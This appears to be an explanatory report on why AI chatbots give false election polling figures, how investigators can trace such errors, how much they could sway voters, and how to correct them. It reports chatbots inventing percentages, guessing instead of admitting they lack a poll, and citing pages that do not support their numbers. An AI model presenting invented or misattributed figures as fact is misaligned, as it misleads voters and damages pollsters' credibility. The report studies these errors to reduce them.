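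Rarity cannot be the whole explanation either. Details of books and articles usually appear in several places, such as journals and authors' own web pages, yet models have often made up references. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, a revised version of their paper) discusses this problem and suggests that a neural network may be a poor way to store such details. The same could be true of the details of a widely reported poll, such as its pollster, dates and row of similar numbers.

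A model may also answer despite internal signs that it should not. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten open models, all much smaller than the leading chatbots. Just before each model wrote its first word, they measured its strongest tendency to begin an answer and its strongest tendency to begin an admission such as "I don't know". Subtracting the second from the first gave a score that was a fairly good guide to whether a question could be answered. In a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the answerable one had the higher score about 81 percent of the time.

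Even so, the models leaned towards answering 27 percent of the unanswerable questions on average, with a range of 11 to 41 percent. Nguyen and colleagues traced this to a small set of components in each model. Those that promoted answering acted early, while those that promoted abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the decision. If larger models work similarly, some invented polling figures come from a failure to abstain, which adding more polls to the training text would not fix.

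### Tests that reward guessing

Further training could teach a model to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that it often fails to because of how developers score their models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can't lower a model's score.

Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of guessing a poll result correctly. If errors cost nothing, a guess earns 0.2 points on average, while abstaining earns 0, so guessing is better. If an error costs 3 points, the average is

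0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2,

and abstaining is much better. In general, if an error costs L points, a guess is worthwhile only when its chance of being right is above L / (1 + L).

| Cost of an error | Guess with a 20% chance | Guess with an 80% chance | Guess only above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0% |
| 1 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 50% |
| 3 | −2.2 | 0.2 | 75% |
| 9 | −7.0 | −1.0 | 90% |

(The 2025 paper lists a cost of 2 for the 75 percent threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

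Kalai and colleagues found that only one of ten widely used tests gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. They also use SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, to show how misleading the usual scoring can be. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6 percent right and 76.8 percent wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0 percent right and only 20.8 percent wrong, because it declined most of the questions. o4-mini ranks higher if only accuracy counts. If a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 3 and declining scored 0, o4-mini would average about −2.1 per question and GPT-5-mini about −0.5.

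The 2026 paper adds an experiment with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. This check reduced errors but lowered accuracy, from 71 to 61 percent for Gemini and from 49 to 42 percent for GPT-5, so a company that cared only about accuracy would have had reason to reject it. When scoring deducted one point per error, the check improved the score of all four models.

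The researchers then stated the scoring rule in the question. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have done better by declining every question. Newer models have replaced them, and SimpleQA tests general facts, but the result gives good reason to distrust a confident percentage that a model of that generation gave without searching.

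This is good evidence that common tests reward guessing, and weaker evidence that they cause models to guess. In a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Santosh Vempala, one of the four authors, described the original work as "entirely theoretical". The later experiment shows which scoring rules would favour a more cautious system, but it does not compare otherwise identical models trained under different rules. The paper also acknowledges that real users rarely say how sure they want a chatbot to be.

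Models also differ too much for a shared incentive to explain everything. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* (2026) tested 57 models on 200 invented names of microbe species, which is similar to asking about a poll nobody took. The models were explicitly allowed to answer "NA" for unknown species, but they classified the imaginary ones in 33.6 percent of answers. The rate was 0.5 percent for GPT-5-nano and 92 percent for a small Llama model. If models differ as much on imaginary polls, the choice of model would matter far more than the shared incentive.

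### Numbers that models predicted in 2024

The best comparison of model-generated percentages with real polls comes from Parikh and colleagues. Their questions began "Predict how" and asked models what share of voters would tell an exit poll, a survey of people who have just voted, that they viewed Kamala Harris or Donald Trump favourably. They averaged the answers of nine model set-ups and compared the averages with five polls from July to October 2024.

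All nine models overestimated Harris's favourability. The median model estimated that about 60 percent of voters viewed her favourably, 10 to 15 points above the polling average, and the estimates from GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo were well over 80 percent. Estimates for Trump were closer, typically off by 5 to 10 points, and whether they were too high or too low depended on the poll. Quinnipiac and ABC News/Ipsos both interviewed people from 23 to 27 August, but the models' estimates for Trump were below Quinnipiac's figure and above ABC's.

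The comparison is inexact because an exit poll covers people who voted, while three of the five polls covered adults in general, one covered registered voters and one covered likely voters. These differences could not plausibly account for a figure above 80 percent for Harris, but they make the smaller errors for Trump hard to interpret.

Internet access did not consistently help. This does not rule out missing information as the cause, because no web page contained the results of an exit poll that had not happened yet. A search could still have found current polls, though, and the models' estimates for Harris should have moved closer to them. Parikh and colleagues suggest that the training text contained skewed impressions of public opinion and much less about Harris as a presidential candidate than about Trump. They did not test these explanations.

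The study also shows that getting the same answer repeatedly doesn't prove a model remembered it, since a model can repeat a guess just as consistently. GPT-4o gave the same estimate for Trump throughout the period, and several models repeated one number for Harris for days at a time. If a model's answers keep changing with search off, though, it is probably guessing.

On 23 September 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet put Harris at 42 percent favourable and 51 percent unfavourable but labelled this "a potential prediction", so the numbers were not invented polling figures. Some models refused to give numbers, and Claude 3 Haiku refused for Harris but not for Trump. The results for each question therefore cover only the models that answered it.

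### Checking whether the numbers fit together

The predictions came from a larger dataset that offers two more ways to investigate a false figure. Cen and colleagues' *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* combined 573 questions with 22 variations in wording. The answers to some questions should have stayed the same throughout the campaign, while others depended on the news. If the stable answers changed, the likely cause was a change in the model or its software. Cen and colleagues found both gradual and sudden shifts, some of which no announced update explained.

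An investigator can copy this design by adding to each day's test a few questions whose correct answers don't change, such as the result of the last election. If the chatbot starts giving wrong polling figures on the same day that its answers about the last election change, an update to the chatbot is a more likely cause than a new web page.

The dataset also allows a test of consistency. The models predicted how all voters, Harris voters and Trump voters would answer the same exit-poll question, and these predictions together imply an election result. Suppose a model predicts that 90 percent of Harris voters, 10 percent of Trump voters and 52 percent of all voters will give a certain answer. If there are only these two groups and Harris voters make up a share w, then

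90w + 10(1 − w) = 52,

so w is 0.525, and the model has implied a narrow win for Harris. Cen and colleagues found that the same model could imply a win for Harris on one question and for Trump on another.

The same check works on a suspicious poll. With search off, the investigator can ask the model for the River Party's support among men, among women and overall. If it gives 18, 14 and 21 percent, the numbers cannot all come from one poll of men and women, because the overall figure has to fall between the other two. Passing the check is much weaker evidence than failing it. Bing Chat's row of averages for Bavaria added up almost perfectly but matched no set of Bavarian polls from the period.

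### Following a search-based answer

When a chatbot searches, it has more opportunities to find the right number and more places to go wrong. It has to write a query, choose a page, identify the latest poll, read the right cell, copy the number and link to the source. Suppose Birch's website has this table on 15 May:

| Party | All voters | Voters under 35 | 2022 election | Change since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
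| Lake Party | 36% | 30% | 41% | −5 |
| Hill Party | 33% | 28% | 27% | +6 |
| River Party | **16%** | 25% | 9% | +7 |
| Others | 15% | 17% | 23% | −8 |

The model usually writes the search query itself. If most of its training text comes from before 2026, it may search for "River Party poll 2025" and get last year's pages. A broad question such as "Is the River Party worth voting for?" may not lead it to search for polls, and it may then give a percentage from memory. De la Fuente and colleagues saw something similar with voting rules. When they asked directly about an identification number on Utah's postal ballots, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the backup check for voters who leave the number out. Only four of 36 answers to broader questions about postal voting explained the check.

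After the search, the chatbot has to choose among the results. An article about Alder's poll may rank above Birch's newer release because more sites link to it, and a page about Cedar's fabricated poll may rank above both. Kalai and colleagues point out that ordinary scoring still rewards a guess when none of the pages contains the answer, so search does not remove the incentive to guess. Two of the three question sets that Nguyen and colleagues used cover this situation by including passages that lack the information needed for an answer.

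A chatbot can misjudge which poll is the latest even when it uses a good page. For example, an article published on 15 May might describe a poll that Alder finished on 5 May, while Birch's release is dated 13 May. If the chatbot goes by the date of the page, it will present Alder's 14 percent as the latest result. It should compare the interview dates instead, but news articles often leave those to the last paragraph.

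The model can misread the table if the software converts the page to plain text first. The River Party's row could become "River Party 16% 25% 9% +7", with the column headings far above it or missing. The model may then report 25 percent, which is the party's support among voters under 35, or 9 percent, its result in 2022. An empty cell can also shift every later number in the row one place to the left. Perplexity's Brazilian table, in which a Datafolha row combined whole numbers with decimals, could contain an error of this kind.

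Even after finding the right cell, the model may change a digit, or average Birch's 16 percent with Alder's 14 and attribute the 15 to Birch. The number and the link can also be wrong independently. A correct 16 percent may link to the article about Alder, or an invented 21 percent may link to Birch's release. Similarly, Bing Chat's figures in 2023 often differed from the pages it cited.

The wrong number itself often narrows down the possibilities. Here are some answers that the chatbot might present as Birch's latest result:

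| Answer | Possible origin | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | Alder's poll | Does the linked page describe an older poll? |
| 15% | Average of Alder and Birch, or the "Others" row | Does the answer mention an average? |
| 25% | Column for voters under 35 | Do the other parties also have their under-35 results? |
| 9% | Column for the 2022 election, or memory | Does 9% also appear with search off? |
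| 7% | Column for change since 2022 | Does the Hill Party get 6%? |
| 24% | Cedar's fabricated poll | Is there a page about Cedar among the results? |
| 21% | No known source, so probably memory | Do repeated answers give different numbers? |

Asking the chatbot for every party's figure helps identify the source of a false one. A single number can match several cells by chance, as 15 percent does here, but an answer of 30, 28 and 25 percent for the three main parties almost certainly comes from the under-35 column.

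To confirm the cause, the investigator can take over the chatbot's steps one at a time. The investigator can first supply a precise query, such as "Birch poll River Party May 2026". If the answer is still wrong, they can give the chatbot the address of Birch's page, then paste in the page's plain text, and finally paste in the clean table. The first change that reliably produces 16 percent identifies the step that failed. For example, if the address is not enough but the pasted text is, the chatbot could not open the page. If only the clean table works, the chatbot could not make sense of the page's layout.

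### Errors that several chatbots share

Asking other chatbots the same question can also help to locate a fault. In the audit of voting rules by de la Fuente and colleagues, five of the six chatbots said Arizona voters had five business days to fix a signature problem on a postal ballot, but a temporary law had changed this to five calendar days for the 2026 elections. At most 70 percent of any chatbot's answers on Arizona were complete and accurate, and the best and worst chatbots were only 23 points apart. The researchers concluded that up-to-date information was probably hard to find.

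For Ohio, by contrast, the best chatbot gave complete and accurate answers 83 percent of the time and the worst 30 percent. If one chatbot could find and use the right information, a lack of information on the web was not the main problem. The researchers attributed the gap to differences in the models' abilities.

The same reasoning applies to polls. If six chatbots all give the River Party 14 percent, Birch's release may be hard for search engines to find, which the pollster could fix by improving its website. If five give 16 percent and one gives 21, the fault probably lies with that one chatbot.

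Chatbots can make the same error without having read the same page. All nine model set-ups in the favourability study overestimated Harris, including those without internet access, perhaps because they had learned from similar text. The investigator should repeat the comparison with search off. If the chatbots still give 14 percent, they may have learned the same old number in training. If they give different figures or decline to answer, the 14 percent most likely came from the pages they found when searching.

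## How to judge the harm from a false polling figure

A false polling figure changes an election only if people see it, believe it and then vote differently or stay at home. The number of votes it changes can be estimated by multiplying the number of voters by four shares:

votes changed = V × a × f × b × c,

where V is the number of eligible voters, a is the share of them who ask a chatbot about polls, f is the share of those people who get a false figure, b is the share of those who believe it, and c is the share of believers who act on it. If a million people can vote, 2 percent ask, 10 percent of them get a false figure, half believe it and 5 percent of the believers act, the figure changes 50 votes.

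Surveys give a rough ceiling for *a* and some idea of *b*, and studies of real polls offer indirect evidence about *c*. The main unknown is *f*, because no published audit gives a rate of false polling figures for the chatbots people use now.

### How many people ask

Before the US midterms of November 2026, survey estimates of the share of people using AI for election information ranged from 8 to 21 percent, depending on the question. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reports that 8 percent of 5,273 adults told the Pew Research Center in October that they were using chatbots to get this information, which corresponds to roughly 20 million US adults. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, describes a September AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 adults, in which 21 percent had used or planned to use AI to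 learn about a candidate or ballot issue, and 10 percent had used or planned to use it to decide whom to vote for.

*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports that 76 percent of these users looked up candidates' positions, 71 percent checked things they had heard elsewhere and 40 percent wanted suggestions on how to choose. Looking up polls was not among the reported purposes, though someone who asked whether a candidate was really ahead might be counted in the 71 percent.

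Records of real conversations suggest that elections are a minor topic. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, classified 4.3 million conversations from three public collections. In the largest, a set of ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to July 2025, 3.3 percent were political, and 4.8 percent of those were about elections and voting. That is about one conversation in 630, including questions about how to register to vote. The people in these collections are not a representative sample of users or voters. A tiny share can also still be a large number, because ChatGPT users were sending about 18 billion messages a week by July 2025. If one in 10,000 concerned election polls, that would be 1.8 million a week.

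A false polling figure can affect decisions other than a vote. In spring 2026, the media regulator of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia had 2,009 chatbot users research political topics with a chatbot built into a questionnaire. Its report, Medienanstalt NRW's *Zwischen Suchmaschine und Gesprächspartner* (2026), quotes one participant who wanted to know how likely the far-right AfD was to win the September election in Mecklenburg-Vorpommern. The participant was planning to move there and was worried. The report includes the quote to illustrate how people phrase questions, not to show how common such questions are.

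Some people see AI-written answers without opening a chatbot, because search engines show AI summaries in their results. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77 percent of US adults see these summaries at least sometimes. It is unknown how many of them see polls there, and Google had begun replacing many of its election summaries with plain links in early 2026.

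### How many believe the answer

People who use chatbots for politics mostly trust them. Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check* reports a May 2026 poll for the Rainey Center, a US policy organisation, in which 59 percent of voters who already used AI for political information trusted the answers. Trust was much lower among other voters. For *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,499 eligible UK voters just after the July 2024 general election. Up to 13 percent had used chatbots for political information relevant to their vote, and 87 percent of those who used them for politics found them accurate.

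People who distrust chatbots in general may still believe a particular false number. Haner (2026) reports in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* that 57 percent of Americans who ever get news from chatbots say they encounter inaccurate information at least sometimes. These users are presumably suspicious of some answers, but to notice a false poll they need to know roughly what the real ones show.

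Few readers seem likely to check a polling figure in a chatbot's answer. Chapekis and Lieb (2025), in *Google users are less likely to click on links*, analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 and found that people very rarely clicked on the sources cited in Google's AI summaries. People may click more often when they search about elections, since someone who cares about a close race has more reason to look further.

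A decimal point may also make a number more convincing. *Show Me the Numbers* (Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer, 2014) found that people took a precise estimate as a sign that its source was confident. By that reasoning, "6.7 percent" should be more persuasive than "about 7 percent", even if the chatbot made up both. But the experiments did not involve election polls or chatbots, and because many pollsters publish whole numbers, a reader who follows polls closely might find the decimal odd. Researchers could test this directly and cheaply by randomly showing people the same false poll with or without a decimal and a named pollster, then asking what they think the party's support is.

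### What polls do to turnout and votes

The largest effect on turnout comes from a natural experiment in France. Until a reform in 2005, some overseas territories were still voting after exit polls had revealed who had won on the mainland. *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting* (Morton, Muller and colleagues, 2015) uses the reform to estimate that knowing the result lowered turnout by about 11 percentage points. Those who still voted were also more likely to choose the expected winner, which political scientists call a bandwagon effect.

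A chatbot's answer three weeks before an election is much weaker information than an exit poll on election day, so 11 points is best treated as an extreme case. *One in a Million* (Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues, 2020) tested something closer to a chatbot's answer. Before the 2010 elections for US state governors, voters were randomly shown either a poll with a close race or one with a clear leader. Those who saw the close poll expected a closer race, but they were no more likely to vote. A much larger experiment in 2014 also found little effect on turnout. In the formula, b was substantial and c was close to zero.

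The harm also depends on whether the number is a vote share or a chance of winning. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) compared forecasts of each kind. Seeing a candidate's chance of winning made people more certain of the result and, in a game where voting cost money, less likely to vote. Chatbots that cite betting markets are therefore a concern even when they label the odds correctly. Mistaking such odds for poll results could make a close race look like a landslide, though the researchers did not test that.

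Polls can also help people vote tactically, which means choosing a less preferred candidate who has a better chance. *An Experiment on Coordination in Multi-Candidate Elections* (Forsythe, Myerson and colleagues, 1993) describes laboratory elections in which groups of 14 people earned money according to who won. Six people in each group backed one candidate. The other eight wanted to stop that candidate but were split evenly between two others. Without polls or earlier results, the eight often divided their votes and lost. A poll before the vote helped them unite behind whichever of their two candidates was ahead. A false poll could make real voters unite behind the weaker candidate, or convince them they had no need to unite.

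Chatbots can have larger effects when they argue for a side. Heise's *AI chatbots can change political preferences more than election advertising* describes experiments before elections in the United States, Britain and Poland in which conversations shifted preferences by up to 10 points. A single wrong percentage is unlikely to shift preferences nearly as much, because it doesn't give anyone a reason to like a candidate more.

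The UK survey contains one more clue about c. Among people who used chatbots for political information, 40 percent felt some influence on their voting intentions. About a fifth of that group, or 8 percent of users, said it discouraged them from voting. These are people's own impressions, and the question was about chatbots in general.

### A false 4 percent where parties need 5

Small errors have unusually large consequences near an electoral threshold. Suppose two million people vote in a state where a party needs 5 percent of the vote to win seats. The fictional Marsh Party has 6 percent, or 120,000 votes, but a chatbot keeps putting it at 4 percent, the figure Bing Chat gave for the Freie Wähler. Supporters who believe the chatbot may switch to another party because they think a vote for the Marsh Party would elect nobody.

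The table follows the party's supporters through the chain, with one moderate set of guesses and one very pessimistic set:

| Step | Moderate | Very pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Marsh Party supporters | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| Use AI for election information | 8%: 9,600 | 21%: 25,200 |
| Ask about polls | 25%: 2,400 | 50%: 12,600 |
| Get the false 4 percent | 10%: 240 | 75%: 9,450 |
| Believe it | 59%: 142 | 87%: 8,222 |
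| Switch to another party | 10%: 14 | 25%: 2,055 |

The shares of people who use AI and who believe it come from the American and British surveys. The 75 percent is the share of Bing Chat's answers about Bavarian polls that were wrong in 2023. The other figures are assumptions, and anyone with better numbers can replace them.

The Marsh Party keeps its seats in both columns. To fall below 100,000 votes, it would have to lose more than 20,000 supporters because of the chatbot. Even under the pessimistic assumptions, that is about four in five of its supporters who use AI for election information.

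The outcome changes if the party's real support is 5.05 percent, or 101,000 votes. Under the moderate guesses it now loses 12 votes, which makes no difference. Under the pessimistic ones it loses about 1,730, which puts it below the threshold and leaves the other 99,000 votes without representation. A margin this thin occurred in Germany's federal election of February 2025, when the BSW party won 4.98 percent and missed the threshold by fewer than 10,000 votes out of nearly 50 million.

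A false 4 percent might not even hurt the party, because supporters of a larger ally sometimes vote for a small party to get it over the threshold. Before the January 2013 election in the German state of Lower Saxony, polls had the liberal FDP at around 5 percent. It won 9.9 percent, with many votes from people who would normally have voted for its conservative partner, the CDU. A small party with no such ally would be less likely to get this kind of help.

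The estimate also assumes that everyone gets the same wrong number. If half the false answers put the Marsh Party at 4 percent and half put it at 9, some supporters will leave while other voters join, and the net effect may be close to zero. Repeating the same false figure to everyone for weeks is more dangerous than giving an equal number of false answers that err in different directions, so an estimate of harm needs to include the direction of the errors as well as their frequency.

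If a journalist or a campaign copies a chatbot's false figure into an article or a post, people who never use chatbots will see it. That single answer can matter more than thousands that are never published.

### Pollsters, news outlets and trust in the result

A false polling figure can damage a pollster's reputation even if nobody changes their vote. In the made-up state used earlier, a chatbot said the pollster Birch had the River Party at 21 percent, when Birch's poll had it at 16. If the party then wins 16 percent, Birch's poll was exactly right, but people who remember the chatbot's answer will think the poll was off by five points, and Birch can't correct an answer it never saw.

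News outlets have the same problem when a chatbot cites them for a number they did not publish. In *Audience Use and Perceptions of AI Assistants for News* (2025), the BBC and the research company Ipsos found that many British adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its reporting contained errors. The question was hypothetical, so the answers show how people expect to react, not whether any outlet has lost trust.

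The damage is probably greatest where pollsters are already under attack. Deutsche Welle reports that, before Brazil's October 2026 elections, fake videos and campaigns against polling institutes exploited doubts about how polls work. Someone running such a campaign could use a screenshot of a chatbot attributing a wildly wrong number to a well-known institute.

A false poll can also make an honest result look suspicious. Anyone who believed Median Strategies' fake poll for Wisconsin would have had to explain how a candidate with a 23-point lead lost, and fraud is one explanation people give. This harm has its own version of c, the share of believers who reject the result, which nobody has measured for polls from chatbots. The harm should grow with the gap between the false figure and the actual count, whereas a threshold effect can depend on a single point.

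### Reasons to expect little harm

Voters already cope with wrong polls. AAPOR's review of the 2020 US presidential election found that national polls missed the margin between the candidates by 4.5 points on average, the largest error in 40 years. Dimock (2026), in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*, adds that pollsters can't reliably predict who will turn out and that fake respondents are getting into cheap online surveys. If a chatbot's figure is two points off, the reader may be no worse informed than someone who read a genuine poll. A figure that is 12 points off can do more harm, but it is also easier to recognise as wrong.

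Most voters also see other sources. In the UK survey, 54 percent had used television for political information in the previous four weeks, compared with 9 percent who named chatbots. Mediaite's *Overhyped?* reports that only 1 percent of US adults turn first to a chatbot for breaking news, while 36 percent go to their preferred news organisation. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 63 percent of US adults were not comfortable using a chatbot to help choose a candidate. A supporter of the Marsh Party who has heard "6 percent" on the news all week may ignore a chatbot that gives 4 percent.

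The best evidence for this view is an experiment that Luettgau and colleagues ran alongside their survey at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. They asked 1,147 UK residents to rate, on a seven-point scale, how far they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each person then researched two of these subjects with either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model) or a search engine, and rated the statements again.

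Researching a subject made people more likely to believe the true statements and less likely to believe the false ones, by almost the same amount whether they used a chatbot or search. In the statistical model, the effect of research was 0.26, and the difference between chatbots and search was 0.02. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes on average, compared with 20 for search users. In a further experiment with 1,711 people, GPT-4o did no more harm when the researchers told it to be persuasive or to flatter users' existing views.

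Other experiments support the same conclusion. Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, randomly assigned Americans to use ChatGPT, Google or no help on questions about crime rates and vaccine safety. ChatGPT users learned more than people without help, and about as much as Google users. Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some California voters a chatbot that could draw on the official guide to the state's November 2024 referendums. These voters answered in-depth questions better and were less overconfident than voters who used an ordinary digital guide.

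This is good evidence that chatbots don't generally leave voters misinformed, but it is weaker evidence about polls. A model's training data contains thousands of consistent pages on vaccine safety and climate change, but not on last week's poll. Luettgau and colleagues did not test the newest chatbots with web search, which should do better on recent polls. Their average could also hide a rare, serious error, because a chatbot that informs 99 people well and gives the hundredth a false poll would still score well on average.

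The 95 percent interval for the difference between chatbots and search ran from −0.09 to 0.13. Luettgau and colleagues point out that this interval contains the whole range of effects they had defined in advance as negligible. To show that two methods are practically equivalent, the interval would normally have to fit inside that range instead. The experiment therefore found no sign of a difference but did not rule out a small one.

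The argument that voters have other sources is strongest for national races and weakest for local ones. Dimock notes that some states and localities have no reliable polls because good ones have become so expensive. In such a race, a voter who gets a false figure from a chatbot may never see a real one, and a few hundred votes are more likely to decide the winner.

### Whether a false poll has changed votes

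There is no documented case of a chatbot's false polling figure changing anyone's vote or the result of an election. The Freie Wähler did about as well in Bavaria as the real polls suggested, so Bing Chat's false figure of 4 percent for the party had no visible effect.

The lack of a documented case is only modest evidence that the harm is small, because conversations with chatbots are private, ballots are secret, and the likely effects are too small to see in election results. Even a controlled experiment would need around 39,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a one-point change in support for a candidate who has about half the vote. Researchers would need far fewer people to test whether a false figure is believed, because in the experiments with real polls, expectations changed much more easily than votes.

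## How to correct the problem and test the correction

A company can give its chatbot a maintained database of polls, check the numbers in each answer before showing it, train the model to reply that it has no poll when it lacks one, or block election questions. Which of these helps depends on where the false figures come from.

| Kind of figure | Poll database | Number check | Training to abstain | Blocking |
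|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | Prevents most | Catches many | Prevents many | Prevents it |
| Misreported | Prevents it if software copies the number | Catches it only by comparing party and date too | Little effect | Prevents it |
| Outdated | Prevents it if the database is current | Usually misses it | Little effect | Prevents it |
| False-source | Prevents it only if the database rejects the poll | Misses it | Little effect | Prevents it |

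Blocking looks best in this table only because the table leaves out the correct answers that it also prevents.

The hypothetical chatbot investigated earlier had two faults: its search often missed Birch's new poll, and its model guessed when the search found nothing. A database would compensate for the poor search, and training would reduce the guessing. A number check alone would not have caught Alder's older 14 percent, because that number was on the page.

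### A poll database the chatbot has to use

A poll database stores each poll as a record with the race, pollster, interview dates, sample size and results. When someone asks how the River Party is doing, the model turns the question into a query for that race, and the database returns the polls with the latest interview dates first. The safest design has ordinary software copy the number into the answer, with the details beside it:

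> River Party, state election: 16% (Birch, 1,200 voters, 9–12 May 2026)

The model writes only the sentences around the line of poll results that the software inserts, so it can't read the wrong column or change a digit. If the query returns nothing, the software can insert "no poll found for this race" so that the model doesn't fill the gap with a guess. The model could still query the wrong race, so the line should also name the race.

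The chatbot has to query the database every time. A source helps much less if the model can ignore it or if it appears only beside the answer. OpenAI and Anthropic both arranged for trusted voting information before the 2026 US midterms, but *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) found that their chatbots still made significant errors. Schaul and Duncan asked six chatbots for voter guides to addresses in every US county and analysed more than 3,000 guides. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. Anthropic's arrangement is a banner that links to voting information, so it cannot correct a name or a number in the answer.

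Giving a model the right documents doesn't stop it from guessing either. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, tested a small Llama model on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents. The documents raised the share of correct answers from 40.1 to 48.8 percent, but the share of false answers fell only from 44.5 to 43.5 percent. Most of the gain came from questions the model had declined to answer without them. This result is a good reason to have software insert the numbers, although a well-organized database should work better than retrieved documents, and today's leading models are far more capable than this one.

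The main cost is the staff needed to enter new polls within hours, cover small races as well as national ones, and decide which pollsters to trust. Aggregators already do much of this work, so an AI company could pay one of them for its data.

A chatbot that takes its polling numbers from an aggregator would repeat the aggregator's mistakes. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) searched the 151,872 answers in its midterm audit for polls by Wedgewood, the firm that admitted on 20 October 2026 to fabricating data. It found 869 answers that quoted one, across 15 of the 63 races and on 83 of the 85 days of testing. None cited Wedgewood's own website, and most linked to poll aggregators.

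These are false-source figures, not invented ones, and they accounted for about 0.6 percent of all the answers. The full share of false-source figures in the audit is at least that high, because this count covers only one fake firm and many of the questions were not about polls.

The links don't reliably show where a chatbot got a number. Of the 869 answers, 261 cited RealClearPolling, although Real Clear Politics had excluded Wedgewood from its averages. Those answers probably took the fake poll from another page and cited several sites together. The counts for each chatbot are also hard to interpret. Copilot quoted Wedgewood in 298 answers, ChatGPT in 258, Claude in 147 and Gemini in 13. Gemini's count may be lower because it chose better sources or because it gave fewer polls.

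Showing the sample size would not have helped much. In the Georgia races, 34 of 122 answers presented Wedgewood's poll as the latest survey and 23 gave its sample size, which probably made the fake poll look more reliable. It would be better to give each record a status, such as "accepted", "under review" or "withdrawn". The chatbot could leave out polls under review, or mention them with a warning. Withdrawn polls should stay in the database with their label, so that someone who asks about a Wedgewood poll learns that it was fake. The drawback is that some honest new pollsters would have to wait for their polls to be accepted.

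### Checking the numbers in a draft answer

A number check compares each figure in the model's draft with the text that the search retrieved. Suppose the search finds this text on Birch's website:

> Birch poll, 9–12 May 2026, 1,200 voters: Lake Party 36%, Hill Party 33%, River Party 16%, others 15%. Among voters under 35, the River Party has 25%.

The model drafts this answer:

> Birch has the Lake Party at 36 percent, 3 points ahead of the Hill Party at 33. The River Party is at 25 percent, up from 11 in April.

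A simple program picks out the five numbers and looks for each one in the text:

| Number in the draft | In the text? | Correct? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Party, 36% | Yes | Yes | Rightly passed |
| Hill Party, 33% | Yes | Yes | Rightly passed |
| Lead, 3 points | No | Yes, since 36 − 33 = 3 | Wrongly flagged |
| River Party, 25% | Yes, for voters under 35 | No, it has 16% | **Missed** |
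| River Party in April, 11% | No | No, Birch had no April poll | Rightly flagged |

The program catches the invented 11 percent but misses the more important error, which is in the figure for the River Party's current support. It also flags a correct subtraction as an error.

A stricter check compares the party, pollster, dates and group of voters as well as the number, and recalculates any leads or averages. It would reject the 25 percent figure. But it has to match each number to its labels, and on a messy web page that may require another AI model, which can make the same mistake as the one that wrote the draft. The check is much more reliable if the numbers come from a database with named columns.

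The simple check is weaker on long pages. If an aggregator's page contains 30 different whole-number percentages between 1 and 50, a random guess in that range has a 60 percent chance of matching one. Letting the model retry until a number passes makes this worse, because the chance that at least one of three random guesses matches is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94 percent. Allowing one retry and then removing the number if it fails again is safer.

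The check also slows the chatbot down, because the software has to hold back each number until it has checked it, whereas many chatbots display an answer as the model writes it. Comparing the answer with the retrieved text won't catch a Wedgewood poll, because the number in the answer matches the one on the page.

### Training a model to say it has no poll

Common tests give no credit for answering "I don't know", so training has to reward that answer. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same question, a program scores them, and training makes the ones with above-average scores more likely.

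Suppose a model without search writes four answers about a May poll it has never seen: 12 percent, 18 percent, 21 percent and "I have no poll for this". The true figure is 16 percent. If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores −1, all four score −1, so training doesn't favor the admission of uncertainty over the invented figures. Wei and colleagues instead gave 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an admission of uncertainty and −1 for a false answer. Under that scoring, the four answers average −0.75 and the admission scores 0, so training favors it.

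With this reward and retrieved documents, the small Llama model's false answers on CRAG fell from 43.5 to 19.4 percent. Correct answers rose from 48.8 to 56.6 percent, and the share of questions it declined rose from about 8 to 24 percent. Without documents, false answers fell by a similar amount, but correct answers also fell, from 40.1 to 38.7 percent. So the training works best alongside retrieval, which gives the model information it can use to answer correctly.

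Other researchers found a higher cost. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, trained the same Llama model in several ways on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, without retrieval:

| Training | Correct | Declined | False | Correct, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only an instruction to decline when unsure | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | 41% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% | 56% |
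| Three-way reward, as in *TruthRL* | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 75% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 72% |

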